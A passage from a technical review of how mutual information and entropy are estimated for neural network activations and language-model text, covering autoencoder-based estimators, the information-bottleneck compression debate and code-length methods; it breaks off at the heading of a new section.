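The second pair shares a hundred times as much information as the third but has a sliced value about 400 times smaller. Similarly, a model that repeats one feature across many units would score higher than a model that stores a hundred separate features. *Curse of Slicing* (2025) argues more generally that the measure favours redundancy over information content. It also warns that some effects that studies have attributed to their data may be artefacts of the projections. The sliced value also depends on scale. Reducing the variance of the shared coordinate in the first row to 0.01, as in the earlier example, would lower the sliced value by another factor of about 10,000.

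*k-Sliced Mutual Information* (2022) projects onto k directions at once, which preserves more of the information. With k = 10, the value in the first row rises to about 0.007 bits, still 400 times too low. Sliced mutual information is a valid measure of dependence, and a value reliably above zero shows that the variables are related. But it cannot be used as the number of bits that two representations share.

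### Autoencoders and latent mutual information

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses its input to a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from the code. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, so an autoencoder trained on X alone has much the same weakness as principal components. Gowri and colleagues give the example of two variables with thousands of coordinates that are all independent except for one strongly related pair. Compressing the two variables separately is unlikely to keep that pair.

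Their method, latent mutual information (LMI), adds a reason to keep it:

1. Split the sample into two halves.
2. On the first half, train one encoder for X and one for Y, each with a code of eight numbers by default. Four decoders reconstruct X and Y from each of the two codes, and training minimises the sum of the four errors, each averaged over coordinates.
3. Encode the second half and apply the nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov and colleagues to the codes.

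The two decoders that predict one variable from the other's code are what distinguish LMI from a pair of ordinary autoencoders. Their purpose is to reduce h(X|Z_Y), the term in the loss formula that depends on the compressor. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, so

h(X|Z_Y) ≤ (d/2) log(2πe × MSE)

where d is the number of coordinates in X and MSE is the mean squared error of the prediction. (The paper's version has ½ in place of d/2.) A good prediction of X from Y's code guarantees a low conditional entropy.

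Squared error still depends on scale, though. In the example with 99 private coordinates, storing one private coordinate reduces the summed squared error by 1. Storing the shared coordinate reduces it by 0.0198, of which 0.01 comes from reconstructing the variable itself and 0.0098 from predicting the other variable. LMI's training objective would therefore favour a private coordinate by a factor of about fifty, and the eight numbers would store private coordinates. If all coordinates had variance 1, the objective would favour the shared one by 1.98 to 1. Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, would produce this situation even for rotated data.

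### What LMI recovers

The first tests used Gaussian variables with 10 to 5,000 coordinates, where only one to nine independent pairs of coordinates were dependent on each other. With 2,000 samples and true mutual information of up to 2 bits, LMI was the most accurate of four methods in 83% of settings. The nearest-neighbour estimator, MINE and InfoNCE failed almost completely above 100 coordinates. LMI lost its advantage when every coordinate contributed to the dependence.

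These data were well suited to compression. About half of the coordinates were the shared variables or copies of them, and in X these coordinates had six times the variance of the noise. Principal component analysis would probably also have found the shared variables.

Two further tests used real data with a known amount of shared information, following Lee and Rhee's benchmark. One paired images of the digits 0 and 1. The other paired embeddings from ProtTrans5, a language model trained on protein sequences. The protein dataset had 4,402 samples, and each embedding had 1,024 coordinates. The shared variable was the species a protein came from, and true values ranged from 0 to 1 bit. LMI's estimates were close to the true values on both tests. The nearest-neighbour estimator ranked the datasets well but underestimated their mutual information, and the critic-based estimators nearly always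 returned about zero on the proteins.

Gowri and colleagues then asked whether ProtTrans5 embeddings contain information about which proteins interact. They took thousands of known interacting pairs, estimated the mutual information between the partners' embeddings, and repeated the estimate after shuffling the pairs. They also tested whether LMI could pick out interacting pairs among 170 held-out proteins. The last column gives the probability that a true pair scores higher than a random one, where chance is 0.5.

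| Interaction | Estimate (bits) | After shuffling (bits) | Ranking of held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligand and receptor (a signalling molecule and the protein it binds) | 2.8 | about 0 | 0.87 |
| Kinase and target (an enzyme and a protein it modifies) | 0.8 | about 0 | 0.74 |

The held-out test is good evidence that the embeddings contain interaction information, and it matches the estimates on which kind is easier to predict, but it doesn't confirm the estimated amounts of information.

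Their other application needs more than a lower bound. They compared gene activity in related mouse blood cells, measuring one cell on day 2 and its relatives, grown in separate wells, on day 6. If a cell's measured state on day 2 determined the odds of everything that followed, it would share at least as much information with a day-6 relative as two day-6 relatives share with each other. The estimates were 0.31 bits between day 2 and day 6 and 0.98 bits between day-6 relatives, so Gowri and colleagues conclude that the measured state omits something that affects later development. Earlier studies had reached the same conclusion by other means. But the argument requires the true information between day 2 and day 6 to be small, and LMI could have underestimated it by losing more of the day-2 signal than of the day-6 signal. Comparisons between layers of a network have the same problem, because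 a compressor may preserve one layer better than another.

None of these experiments used a language model trained on ordinary text. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025), which introduced the VCE estimator, comes closer. It takes pairs of language model embeddings of film reviews, 4,000 in all, and compresses each embedding to 16 numbers with an autoencoder. The paper reports that the compression was nearly lossless. But the paired embeddings shared relatively little information, so the result gives little indication of whether 16 numbers could hold everything two language models' activations share about the same text.

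### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders are popular in research on the internals of language models. Only a few of their features are active for any one input, and researchers can often describe an active feature in plain language. But a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has coordinates, so it doesn't solve the dimension problem by itself. One still has to select a few features, or record only whether each one is on or off and count the results.

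For a single feature and a yes-or-no label, counting is enough, as in the example of the unit that fires for dogs. The true mutual information between the feature and the label is a lower bound on what the whole layer contains about the label. The sum over several features is neither a lower nor an upper bound, since features may repeat the same information or be informative only together. Choosing the feature with the highest estimate also biases that estimate upward. With 16,000 features unrelated to the label and 1,000 inputs, the highest plug-in estimate would typically be about 0.01 bits, roughly 16 times the average. Re-estimating the chosen feature's mutual information on a fresh sample removes this selection effect.

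Sparse autoencoders also minimise squared reconstruction error, so they could fail to reconstruct a weak direction that two models share. Low mutual information between the models' features is therefore weak evidence of low mutual information between their activations.

### Compressing both variables together

Abdelaleem and colleagues object that LMI reduces X and Y "independently rather than simultaneously", and they cite their earlier work in which separate compression missed the shared signal. The description fits principal components and ordinary autoencoders, but it is only partly right about LMI, whose cross-predictions connect the two codes. The calculation above shows that this connection can be too weak.

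Their alternative is the separable critic. The two networks that turn x and y into short vectors are already a pair of compressors, trained for the single purpose of recognising real pairs. The VSIB version minimises

I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) − β I(Z_X;Z_Y)

where β sets how much a shared bit is worth compared with a stored one. A private coordinate adds to the first two terms and does nothing for the third, so there is no reward for keeping it however large its variance. The shared coordinate is worth 2.8 bits at any scale. (In practice, a network may still learn from large coordinates first, so whitening could help here too.)

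In the earlier comparison on data with ten hidden pairs, LMI recovered only 1.6 of the 4 bits, even with the larger sample. Its default code can represent only eight of the pairs, but eight pairs carry 3.2 bits, so code size alone wouldn't explain the gap. Joint compression increases the risk of finding chance correlations, as in the example with 200 samples, so a held-out sample is more important.

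Neither approach handles every form of dependence. Gowri and colleagues constructed variables for which knowing Y doesn't change the average value of X, such as the two coordinates of a point near a circle. The best squared-error prediction of X then ignores Y, and LMI reduces to two separate autoencoders. With 1,000 samples, LMI's estimates fell quickly as independent noise coordinates were added, but the MINE and InfoNCE estimates also fell to nearly zero with fewer than ten noise coordinates. Replacing the cross-prediction objective with a critic-based bound on the mutual information between the codes worked better but still failed with eight noise coordinates.

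### Detecting what was lost

The simplest check is to vary the size of the code. Gowri and colleagues did this for Gaussian variables with 1,000 coordinates, four shared pairs, 5,000 samples and a true mutual information of 1 bit.

| Numbers per code | LMI estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.69 |

They suggest choosing the code size with the highest estimate because compression can't add information, though they acknowledge that it can still raise the estimate. Here, this method correctly selects a size of four, but the estimates level off at about 70% of the true value, which shows the limit of the check. Larger codes can hold more information, but they make the nearest-neighbour step harder.

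A second check is to plant a signal of known size. One can append to X and Y a pair of Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.99, independent of everything else, which raises the true mutual information by about 2.8 bits. One then rotates each variable at random to spread the planted signal across its coordinates, compresses again and sees how much the estimate rises. The result depends on the variance of the planted signal. In the example with 99 private coordinates, a planted signal of variance 1 would survive the 99% rule while the real one disappeared. Repeating the test at lower variances shows the weakest signal that the compressor keeps. The protein test above planted a much easier signal, since a simple linear classifier could identify the species more than 98% of the time.

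The third check is to train a critic on the raw activations and evaluate InfoNCE or NWJ on new pairs. If this lower bound is clearly above the compressed estimate, the compressed estimate is too low, because of either the compressor or the estimator applied to the codes. A lower value from the critic is inconclusive, because critics can also underestimate mutual information. On the data in the last table, MINE and InfoNCE both returned approximately zero.

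With principal components, one can also run the critic on the discarded components. In the worked example, this would immediately reveal a correlation of 0.99. Dependence found there doesn't always mean lost information, since the discarded components may repeat what the kept ones contain. If so, adding them back should leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

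## The dispute over compression, from small networks to language models

Since 2017, researchers have tested Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that neural networks compress their input during training, first on small networks and more recently on language models with billions of parameters. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in how they measured mutual information.

### The 2017 experiment

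Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 tanh networks whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each network started from different random weights and trained on a different random 85% of the 4,096 possible inputs. To estimate mutual information, they sorted the units' activations into 30 evenly spaced bins between −1 and 1.

The switch from fitting the labels to compressing the input came after about 350 epochs (passes through the training data), and compression continued for thousands more.

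Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches call for similar adjustments. Once the error is small, the adjustments vary so much between batches that the weights drift almost at random. They argued that this drift, as long as the error stays low, leads to layers that hold as little information about the input as the task allows. The final layers in their experiment were very close to the theoretical limit of the information bottleneck.

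They saw the same two phases on a second artificial problem. On MNIST digits they measured only the weight updates, which also became random, and took this as a sufficient sign that compression would occur. Compression did not always help, because when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, it also removed information about the label.

### Other activation functions and other bins

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. They divided the range between the smallest and largest activations into 100 bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Two other estimators, one based on nearest neighbours and one on a mixture of Gaussians, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

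To explain the difference, they analysed a single unit that multiplies a Gaussian input X by a weight w and outputs tanh(wX). The table shows the information between X and the binned output for 30 bins, calculated from their formula.

| Weight w | Inputs in the two outermost bins | Binned information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

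With a small weight, the outputs fall into a few bins around zero. With a weight near 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30 bins, and with a large weight, nearly all of them are close to −1 or 1. Binned information therefore rises and then falls as a tanh network's weights grow from small to large. But tanh is invertible, so the unit's output determines X exactly at any of these weights. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its positive values keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

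Saxe and colleagues then changed only the bins. When they spaced the bin edges evenly along the input to tanh instead of its output, the compression disappeared in most layers of the same network. When they binned at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout, and only the smallest layers near the output lost any information, very late in training. By the same reasoning, the rising curves for ReLU also depend on a choice of bins, so the exact calculations of Lorenzen and colleagues are better evidence that hidden ReLU layers compress little or not at all.

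The other parts of the theory did worse in experiments. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from the weight updates, and the tanh networks compressed just as much. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted. Linear networks, whose units apply no activation function, did not compress in either of two experiments, but generalised well in one and badly in the other.

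One of their experiments is more favourable to the idea of abstraction. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were noise. Its total information about the input rose, but its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell while it was still learning from the other 30. A network can therefore discard information it does not need while I(X;T) increases, and a plot of the total would not show this.

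The original claim has persisted. According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected Saxe and colleagues' method of estimating mutual information during the public review of the Saxe paper. The 2022 paper reports both phases on MNIST, using a variational estimate. Such an estimate needs a distribution of activations for each input, and the spread of that distribution affects the result much as bin width does. Schwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes the 2017 work and keeps its claim of two phases.

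### Why the true value is constant or infinite

A standard network adds no noise, so the same input always produces the same activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* what this implies for an activation function such as tanh, which never maps two different numbers to the same one.

If there are finitely many inputs, almost any choice of weights gives each input its own activations. Even a layer with two units can do this, because there are infinitely many pairs of real numbers. The activations then identify the input, so I(X;T) equals H(X) in every layer and at every epoch. In the 2017 experiment, H(X) is 12 bits. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite. ReLU is a partial exception because it maps all negative numbers to zero, so two inputs can have identical activations.

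The true mutual information is either constant or infinite, so it cannot fall during training. The curves in the 2017 plot move only because binning the activations discards information, and the amount discarded varies with the weights. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with progressively smaller bins, the curves converged to a flat line at 8.3 nats, or 12 bits.

Adding noise for measurement makes mutual information finite, but it also removes the invariance to rescaling that made the measure attractive for comparing networks. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network that multiplies its input X by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten doesn't change the output. But if X is Gaussian with variance 1 and one adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden unit, the hidden unit carries 3.3 bits of information about X when w₁ = 10 and 0.5 bits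 when w₁ = 1.

### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made noise part of the network. Each hidden unit adds Gaussian noise to its output, during both training and measurement, and passes the sum to the next layer. The true I(X;T) is then finite and can change during training, and the data processing inequality holds from layer to layer. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, contrasts this with earlier studies, in which binning or noise was used only for measurement.

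A little noise barely affected performance. On MNIST, a network made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5.

Knowing the noise also makes estimation easier. The distribution of a layer's activations is the distribution of its noise-free values blurred by the noise, so Goldfeld and colleagues place a Gaussian on each sampled noise-free value and compute the entropy of the mixture. Their error bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, but its constant grows exponentially with the number of units. For one plot, guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples under this bound. They used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the result.

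"Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks" (Goldfeld et al., 2019) explains compression with a single noisy tanh unit and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. If the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the unit's output identifies the input and carries 2 bits. If training squeezes the first three together until the noise hides the gaps, the output identifies only the class and carries 0.81 bits. In the paper's larger experiments, some noisy networks compressed and others did not, but in every case I(X;T) tracked how tightly the activations clustered. The paper also found clustering in ordinary networks without noise, and showed that the binned measurements had been tracking this clustering.

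This supports part of the 2017 result. Activations for inputs of the same class did move closer together, which is roughly what people mean by abstraction. But whether they moved close enough to count as lost information depends on a scale that the researcher must choose. The noise experiment offers one way to choose it, since a network that performs equally well with noise of 0.1 does not rely on differences much smaller than that. Goldfeld and colleagues add evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation.

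### From small networks to language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that the two phases also occur in large language models, and that training ends near the best possible compression. (They describe the 2017 networks as trained on MNIST, although the information planes came from the artificial problems.) Counting binned states is not feasible for layers with thousands of units, so they use a different estimator:

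1. Run 10,000 samples of web text, of up to 512 tokens each, through the model and record every layer's activation vector at each token. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads.)
2. Scale each vector to length 1, and compute its cosine with each of 100 randomly chosen directions.
3. Convert the cosines into 100 weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^(cosine/ε).
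4. Average the weights over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result. Do the same for the tokens that share a label, average these entropies in proportion to how often each label occurs, and subtract.
5. Divide by log 100, so that the maximum is 1, and average over the layers.

The constant ε adjusts for the number of coordinates. In their largest model, vectors have 5,120 coordinates, and a vector's cosine with a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.014. With ε at about 0.0046, a direction with a cosine of 0.014 still gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cosine of zero.

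The labels define the input X and the output Y. At the simplest level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. At higher levels, X is the last two, three or four tokens and Y is the same number of following tokens. Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, where Z is the activations. They define optimality as the ratio of expressivity to complexity.

They applied this to checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of OLMo2, a family of open language models. In the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both quantities first rose, then complexity fell slowly and the ratio climbed. In the 7-billion version, this second phase began at about the time prediction error levelled off. The version with 1 billion parameters fluctuated and moved slowly away from the supposed optimum. The 7-billion version's pattern also appeared with 50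 random directions and with two other text collections. The pattern is less regular in Pythia, another open family, where a model with 1.4 billion parameters showed both phases but one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training.

### What the soft assignment measures

One can treat the weights in step 3 as the probabilities of choosing one of the 100 directions at random. The estimator then measures the mutual information between the label and that choice. By the data processing inequality, the true value of this mutual information is a lower bound on the information the layer contains about the label, and it cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

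The highest token-level complexity of any open model in the study was 0.15, or about 1 bit. Identifying a token in ordinary text takes roughly 10 bits, and a language model that can repeat a passage word for word must keep that information in at least some of its layers. The estimate therefore probably misses nearly all of the information about the token, and it could fall without the model losing any.

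Suppose that during training a model added the same vector to all the activations in a layer, and that this vector was ten times as long as the part of the activations that varies. The true mutual information would stay the same because the change is invertible. But after step 2, all the vectors would point in nearly the same direction, so their weights would be almost identical and the estimate would drop close to zero. As with the binned tanh networks, the curve shows how spread out the activations are at one chosen resolution.

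Conklin and colleagues do not claim to estimate the entropy of a model's true distribution. Their estimates describe a fixed sample of text, and they regard them as useful for comparisons. Comparing checkpoints of one model this way is reasonable, but comparing model families is less safe because different models split text into different tokens, so the labels differ too. These comparisons also do not support the claim that models are close to optimal, which compares a model with a theoretical limit rather than with another model.

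### The simplified bound

The true limit of the information bottleneck is a curve that shows the most expressivity possible for each level of complexity. It can be computed numerically only for small vocabularies, and the calculation of Conklin and colleagues stopped converging beyond about 50,000 tokens. They use the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) instead, and acknowledge that it is generally looser than the true curve. They justify this on the grounds that the curve follows the line until Z holds everything X and Y share. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, that point was at 0.7 of the maximum. This is far above 0.15, but the 0.15 is a fraction of log 100 and the 0.7 probably uses a different scale.

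The line can be far above what any representation can achieve. Suppose X and Y are each one of two equally likely words, and match 89% of the time. They share 0.5 bits. A representation that stores X has a ratio of 0.5, and no representation that depends only on X can have a ratio above (1 − 2 × 0.11)² = 0.61. An optimal model could therefore still lie far below the line. A representation can reach the line with more than zero bits only if X and Y share a feature that can be determined with certainty from either one alone, which is also the condition for an exact natural latent. The current and next tokens of ordinary text are unlikely to share such a feature.

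A model can also legitimately lie above the line, with I(Y;Z) greater than I(X;Z). The data processing inequality gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) only if Z depends on the text through X alone, but the activations at a token depend on everything before it. Suppose a text consists of a random letter, a comma and the same letter again. At the comma, X is always the comma, so I(X;Z) is zero. A model that predicts the next letter must have stored the first one in Z, so I(Y;Z) is positive.

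Rare labels can also push the ratio toward 1. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, each label in step 4 would cover a single vector. The estimates for X and Y would then be the same calculation, and the ratio would be exactly 1 whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues report that models come closer to the line as the sequences get longer, and interpret this as better compression of context. Sparse data would also move models closer to the line. They warn that their four-token estimates are noisy, and say this is why some models appear to cross the line. They consider the three-token estimates reliable because these settle as the sample grows, but many three-token sequences are also rare in a sample of at most 5.1 million tokens. Shuffling the labels among the tokens would show how much of the ratio comes from sparsity.

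### The correlation with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks, which test reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. The table shows the rank correlation of each quantity with the average score. The first three quantities use single tokens as labels.

| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
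| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Ratio of expressivity to complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

The correlation of 0.52 does not depend on the ratio being a distance from any limit, so the problems with the bound do not undermine it. A 95% interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.70 if the models were independent, but models from one family share training data and methods, so the real uncertainty is larger. The correlation might also arise because better-funded developers produce models with both higher scores and higher ratios. Conklin and colleagues also calculate the correlation controlling for the number of parameters, but that is only one possible common cause.

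The ratio did not predict performance on the instruction-following benchmark (correlation 0.07). Preference information predicted the scores best overall, but it measures something closer to ability than to compression because, as Conklin and colleagues point out, the preferred answers in their dataset are often more correct or relevant.

### An estimator that builds in the two phases

Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, also report a fitting phase and a compression phase in language models. They studied models that they had fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task), so their results don't bear on the long initial training that Conklin and colleagues examined. Their method, FlowNIB, estimates both kinds of information with MINE critics and minimises

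−[α Î(X;Z) + (1 − α) Î(Z;Y)]

where α starts near 1 and falls towards 0 on a fixed schedule. The objective therefore begins by rewarding information about the input and ends by rewarding only information about the label. Kowsher and colleagues find that a slower schedule delays compression and a faster one brings it forward. This suggests that the schedule, rather than anything the model would do on its own, determines when the second phase begins.

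Their definition makes the claim even harder to test. They call an information plane well-defined only if, among other conditions, it shows a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. If a network never compressed, its information plane would fail the definition instead of counting as evidence against the theory.

They also scale the estimates by the activations' effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variance. In their consistency theorem, the square of this number appears in the denominator, so doubling the effective dimension at the same mutual information would reduce the scaled value to a quarter of what it was. The theorem assumes that the critics are already optimal, so it does not guarantee consistency for critics trained in practice.

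The paper's main conclusion is that models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, retain more information than models that read only from left to right, such as GPT. The proof compares a left-to-right representation with the same representation plus a right-to-left one, and adding a variable cannot reduce mutual information. But BERT is not GPT with a right-to-left representation added, so the inequality does not apply to the two models. Measurements would have to show the difference, and the paper's measurements come from the same scaled MINE estimates.

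## Entropy and shared information of text from language models' probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole text, so researchers don't have to infer it from counts, distances or a critic. They use these probabilities to estimate how much information a text contains and how much two texts share.

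### Code length as an upper bound on entropy

A model's code length L(X), or cross-entropy, is the average number of bits needed to store a text using a code designed for the model's probabilities. As explained earlier, it is never below the true entropy H(X). Likewise, the model's average code length for the next token given the previous K tokens is never below the true conditional entropy.

A modest number of new texts is enough to estimate a code length, however large the entropy, as long as the code length of any single token is bounded. McAllester and Stratos note that a model meets this condition if it ultimately falls back on a uniform distribution over characters. For example, mixing a model's predictions with 1% of a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens limits each token to 23.3 bits and adds at most 0.015 bits per token to the average. With 30,000 independent tokens, the sampling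 error would then be at most 0.22 bits per token at 99% confidence.

Lower bounds on entropy are much harder, and the theorem described earlier limits them to about 2 ln N nats for N samples. Suppose a program expands a random 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. The output's entropy is at most 128 bits, but a model that can't recover the key needs a million bits to store the output, and no feasible number of samples would reveal that the entropy is so low. A long code length can therefore mean that the text is unpredictable or that the model is a poor predictor.

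In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) report a code length of 2.56 nats per token for 925 short stories from Reddit, using Llama 3.3 70B. This equals 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. They acknowledge that this code length depends on the model as well as the stories and is not a direct measurement of entropy.

### English over 10,000 characters

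In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. He concluded that the uncertainty per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, estimated the entropy with four language models instead: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters each, Qwen3 with 8 billion, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. They averaged the code length over 30,000 passages from web pages, most of them 4,096 tokens long, and converted tokens to characters because each model splits text differently.

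At 100 characters of context, the code lengths fell within Shannon's bounds. They were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters but differed considerably below 100. Poems had longer code lengths than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their curve did seem to level off.

Agreement between the models doesn't show that they are close to the true entropy, since they have similar designs and were trained on similar text. Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's code length with its uncertainty, the entropy of its predicted distribution for the next token. The two matched closely at long contexts for three models, but Qwen3 was overconfident, with an uncertainty below its code length. A perfect model would pass this check, but so would a model that ignored the context and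 always predicted each token's overall frequency. That model's code length would equal its uncertainty, and both would be far above the true conditional entropy.

Scheibner and colleagues infer from the continued fall that characters depend directly on others nearly 10,000 characters away. The inference requires the models to be close to optimal, because distant text may help a weak predictor even if a perfect one would need only the last 500 characters. Their training curves offer some support. In the model they trained themselves, the code length soon came close to its final value at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones. If the bound is loosest at long contexts, the true entropy falls even more steeply than the measured curve.

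As a separate check that needs no language model, Scheibner and colleagues counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and computed the mutual information from the counts. With 93 distinct characters there are 8,649 possible pairs, and they had about a billion samples, so the counting bias is around 6 millionths of a bit. Most of the mutual information disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remained at distances of thousands. On web pages, this remainder fell as the distance to the power −0.12, so a hundredfold increase in distance reduced it by about 40%.

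The counts confirm that distant characters are related, but not that one depends directly on the other, as Scheibner and colleagues acknowledge. A page written entirely in capitals, for instance, creates a relation between any two of its letters. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, explains the slow fall in code length in a similar way. In this account each document has its own hidden grammar η, and the entropy of a document D is

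H(D) = H(D|η) + I(η;D)

A longer context gives more information about η, so the next token is easier to predict. Sentences are independent given η, which is the mediation condition for a natural latent.

The formula fits most of the measured curves well over a wide range of contexts, but this is weak evidence that such a latent exists. The fits are equally good under very different assumptions about how much each token reveals about η. In the fits, the code length eventually levels off at 0.69 to 0.84 bits per character for web pages and Wikipedia, and at 1.20 for poetry. The limits on web pages are 0.72 for OLMo 2, 0.76 for Llama 3.2 and 0.84 for Qwen3, even though the three measured curves are nearly the same at long contexts. For Llama and Qwen3, the measured code length was still falling where the fitted curve had almost levelled off. Scheibner and colleagues consider their data consistent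 with a limit of zero.

### Mutual information as a difference of code lengths

A fall in code length is also an estimate of mutual information. The difference between the code lengths at 100 and 10,000 characters of context estimates how much the earlier 9,900 characters add to what the nearest 100 reveal about the next one. McAllester and Stratos use the same subtraction for any pair of variables. They start from I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) and replace each entropy with the code length of the best model they can train:

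Î(X;Y) = L(X) − L(X|Y)

One model predicts X on its own, and the other predicts X from Y. They call this the difference-of-entropies estimator.

They first tested it on Gaussian vectors with 128 coordinates each. They trained every method for 3,000 steps with 128 new samples per step. The table shows the estimates in nats.

| True value | Difference of entropies | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
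| 4.13 | 4.19 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 |

The InfoNCE (contrastive predictive coding) estimate reaches only its upper limit of ln 128, or 4.85 nats. McAllester and Stratos tuned each method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value. This can't be done with real data, where the true value is unknown, so all of these results are best cases.

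The new estimator also had the advantage that its models were Gaussian, like the data. McAllester and Stratos also tried models based on the logistic distribution, which has the wrong shape, and got 104.16 in the last row. This test is less demanding than it seems, because X is Gaussian both on its own and given Y. The best logistic model therefore misfits both by the same amount, and the errors cancel in the subtraction. With text, the two errors may not match.

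The second test used two datasets of real text. One paired related news articles published within two weeks of each other, and the other paired sentences with their translations, in English and German. McAllester and Stratos trained recurrent networks, the standard language models before transformers, on 68,348 article pairs and 160,239 sentence pairs. The table shows average code lengths on test data, in bits.

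| | X alone | X given its partner | Difference | Difference for shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related articles | 1,633 | 1,512 | 120 | −2.4 |
| Translations | 118 | 63 | 55 | −2.6 |

These amounts are plausible, but nobody knows the true values. With 68,348 pairs, a distribution-free lower bound could not exceed about 39 bits, so no such bound can guarantee the estimate of 120 bits. If the estimate is right, an exact natural latent for two related articles would have to contain about 120 bits.

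### Errors in the two models

Each code length is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between them is not a bound on anything. It equals

Î(X;Y) = I(X;Y) + (excess of L(X)) − (excess of L(X|Y))

where each excess is the gap between a code length and the true entropy. Suppose the true entropy of an article is 1,500 bits, or 1,400 bits given its partner, so that they share 100 bits. Models that need 1,630 and 1,510 bits give an estimate of 120. If the second model is worse and needs 1,600 bits, the estimate drops to 30. If the first model is worse instead and needs 1,750 bits, the estimate rises to 240. The decoder bound of Barber and Agakov avoids this problem only because it uses the true H(X).

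The article estimate is particularly sensitive because it is only 7% of an article's code length. Reducing the first model's code length by 1% would lower the estimate by 16 bits. The translation estimate is nearly half of the code length, and the same improvement would lower it by about 1 bit.

The results for shuffled pairs are slightly negative because the second model did about 2.5 bits worse with an unrelated partner than the first model did with none. The two excesses therefore nearly match when Y is useless, but the second model may not use all the information in Y when Y is related to X. A model that missed half of what two articles share could have the same result on shuffled pairs and underestimate the mutual information of real pairs.

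Overlap between training and test text causes a different error. The bound on entropy assumes that the test texts are new, but a model can encode a memorised text in almost no bits. In *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Shim (2025) found that after 600 tokens of context, Llama 3.3's uncertainty about the next token was 1.5 bits for Kant's *Critique of Judgement* and only 0.12 bits for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Shim takes the lower value as strong evidence of memorisation. If a model had memorised X completely, both code lengths would be close to zero and so would the estimated mutual information, whatever Y contained.

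Overlap can also push the estimate up if training teaches a model how X follows from Y. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) averages log p(y|x) − log p(y) over prompts x and responses y from fixed datasets. This is a difference of code lengths, with the same language model supplying both probabilities. After a small model was trained further on one of the datasets, its average on that dataset rose from 78.2 to 112.4, while its average on a dataset not used in this training fell from 50.3 to 46.5. The model may have learned the style of the responses rather than individual answers, but either way the estimate rose by 44% on the same text.

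Another of their comparisons shows that a model can get worse at predicting responses and still produce a higher estimate. After further training, a model's average log-probability for the responses fell by 24.0 with the prompt and by about 26.4 without it, so the estimate rose by 2.4.

A model can't have been trained on text published after its training data ends, so Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles among their texts. A test of the difference estimator would need text published after the training cutoff for both X and Y.

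### Text that the model writes itself

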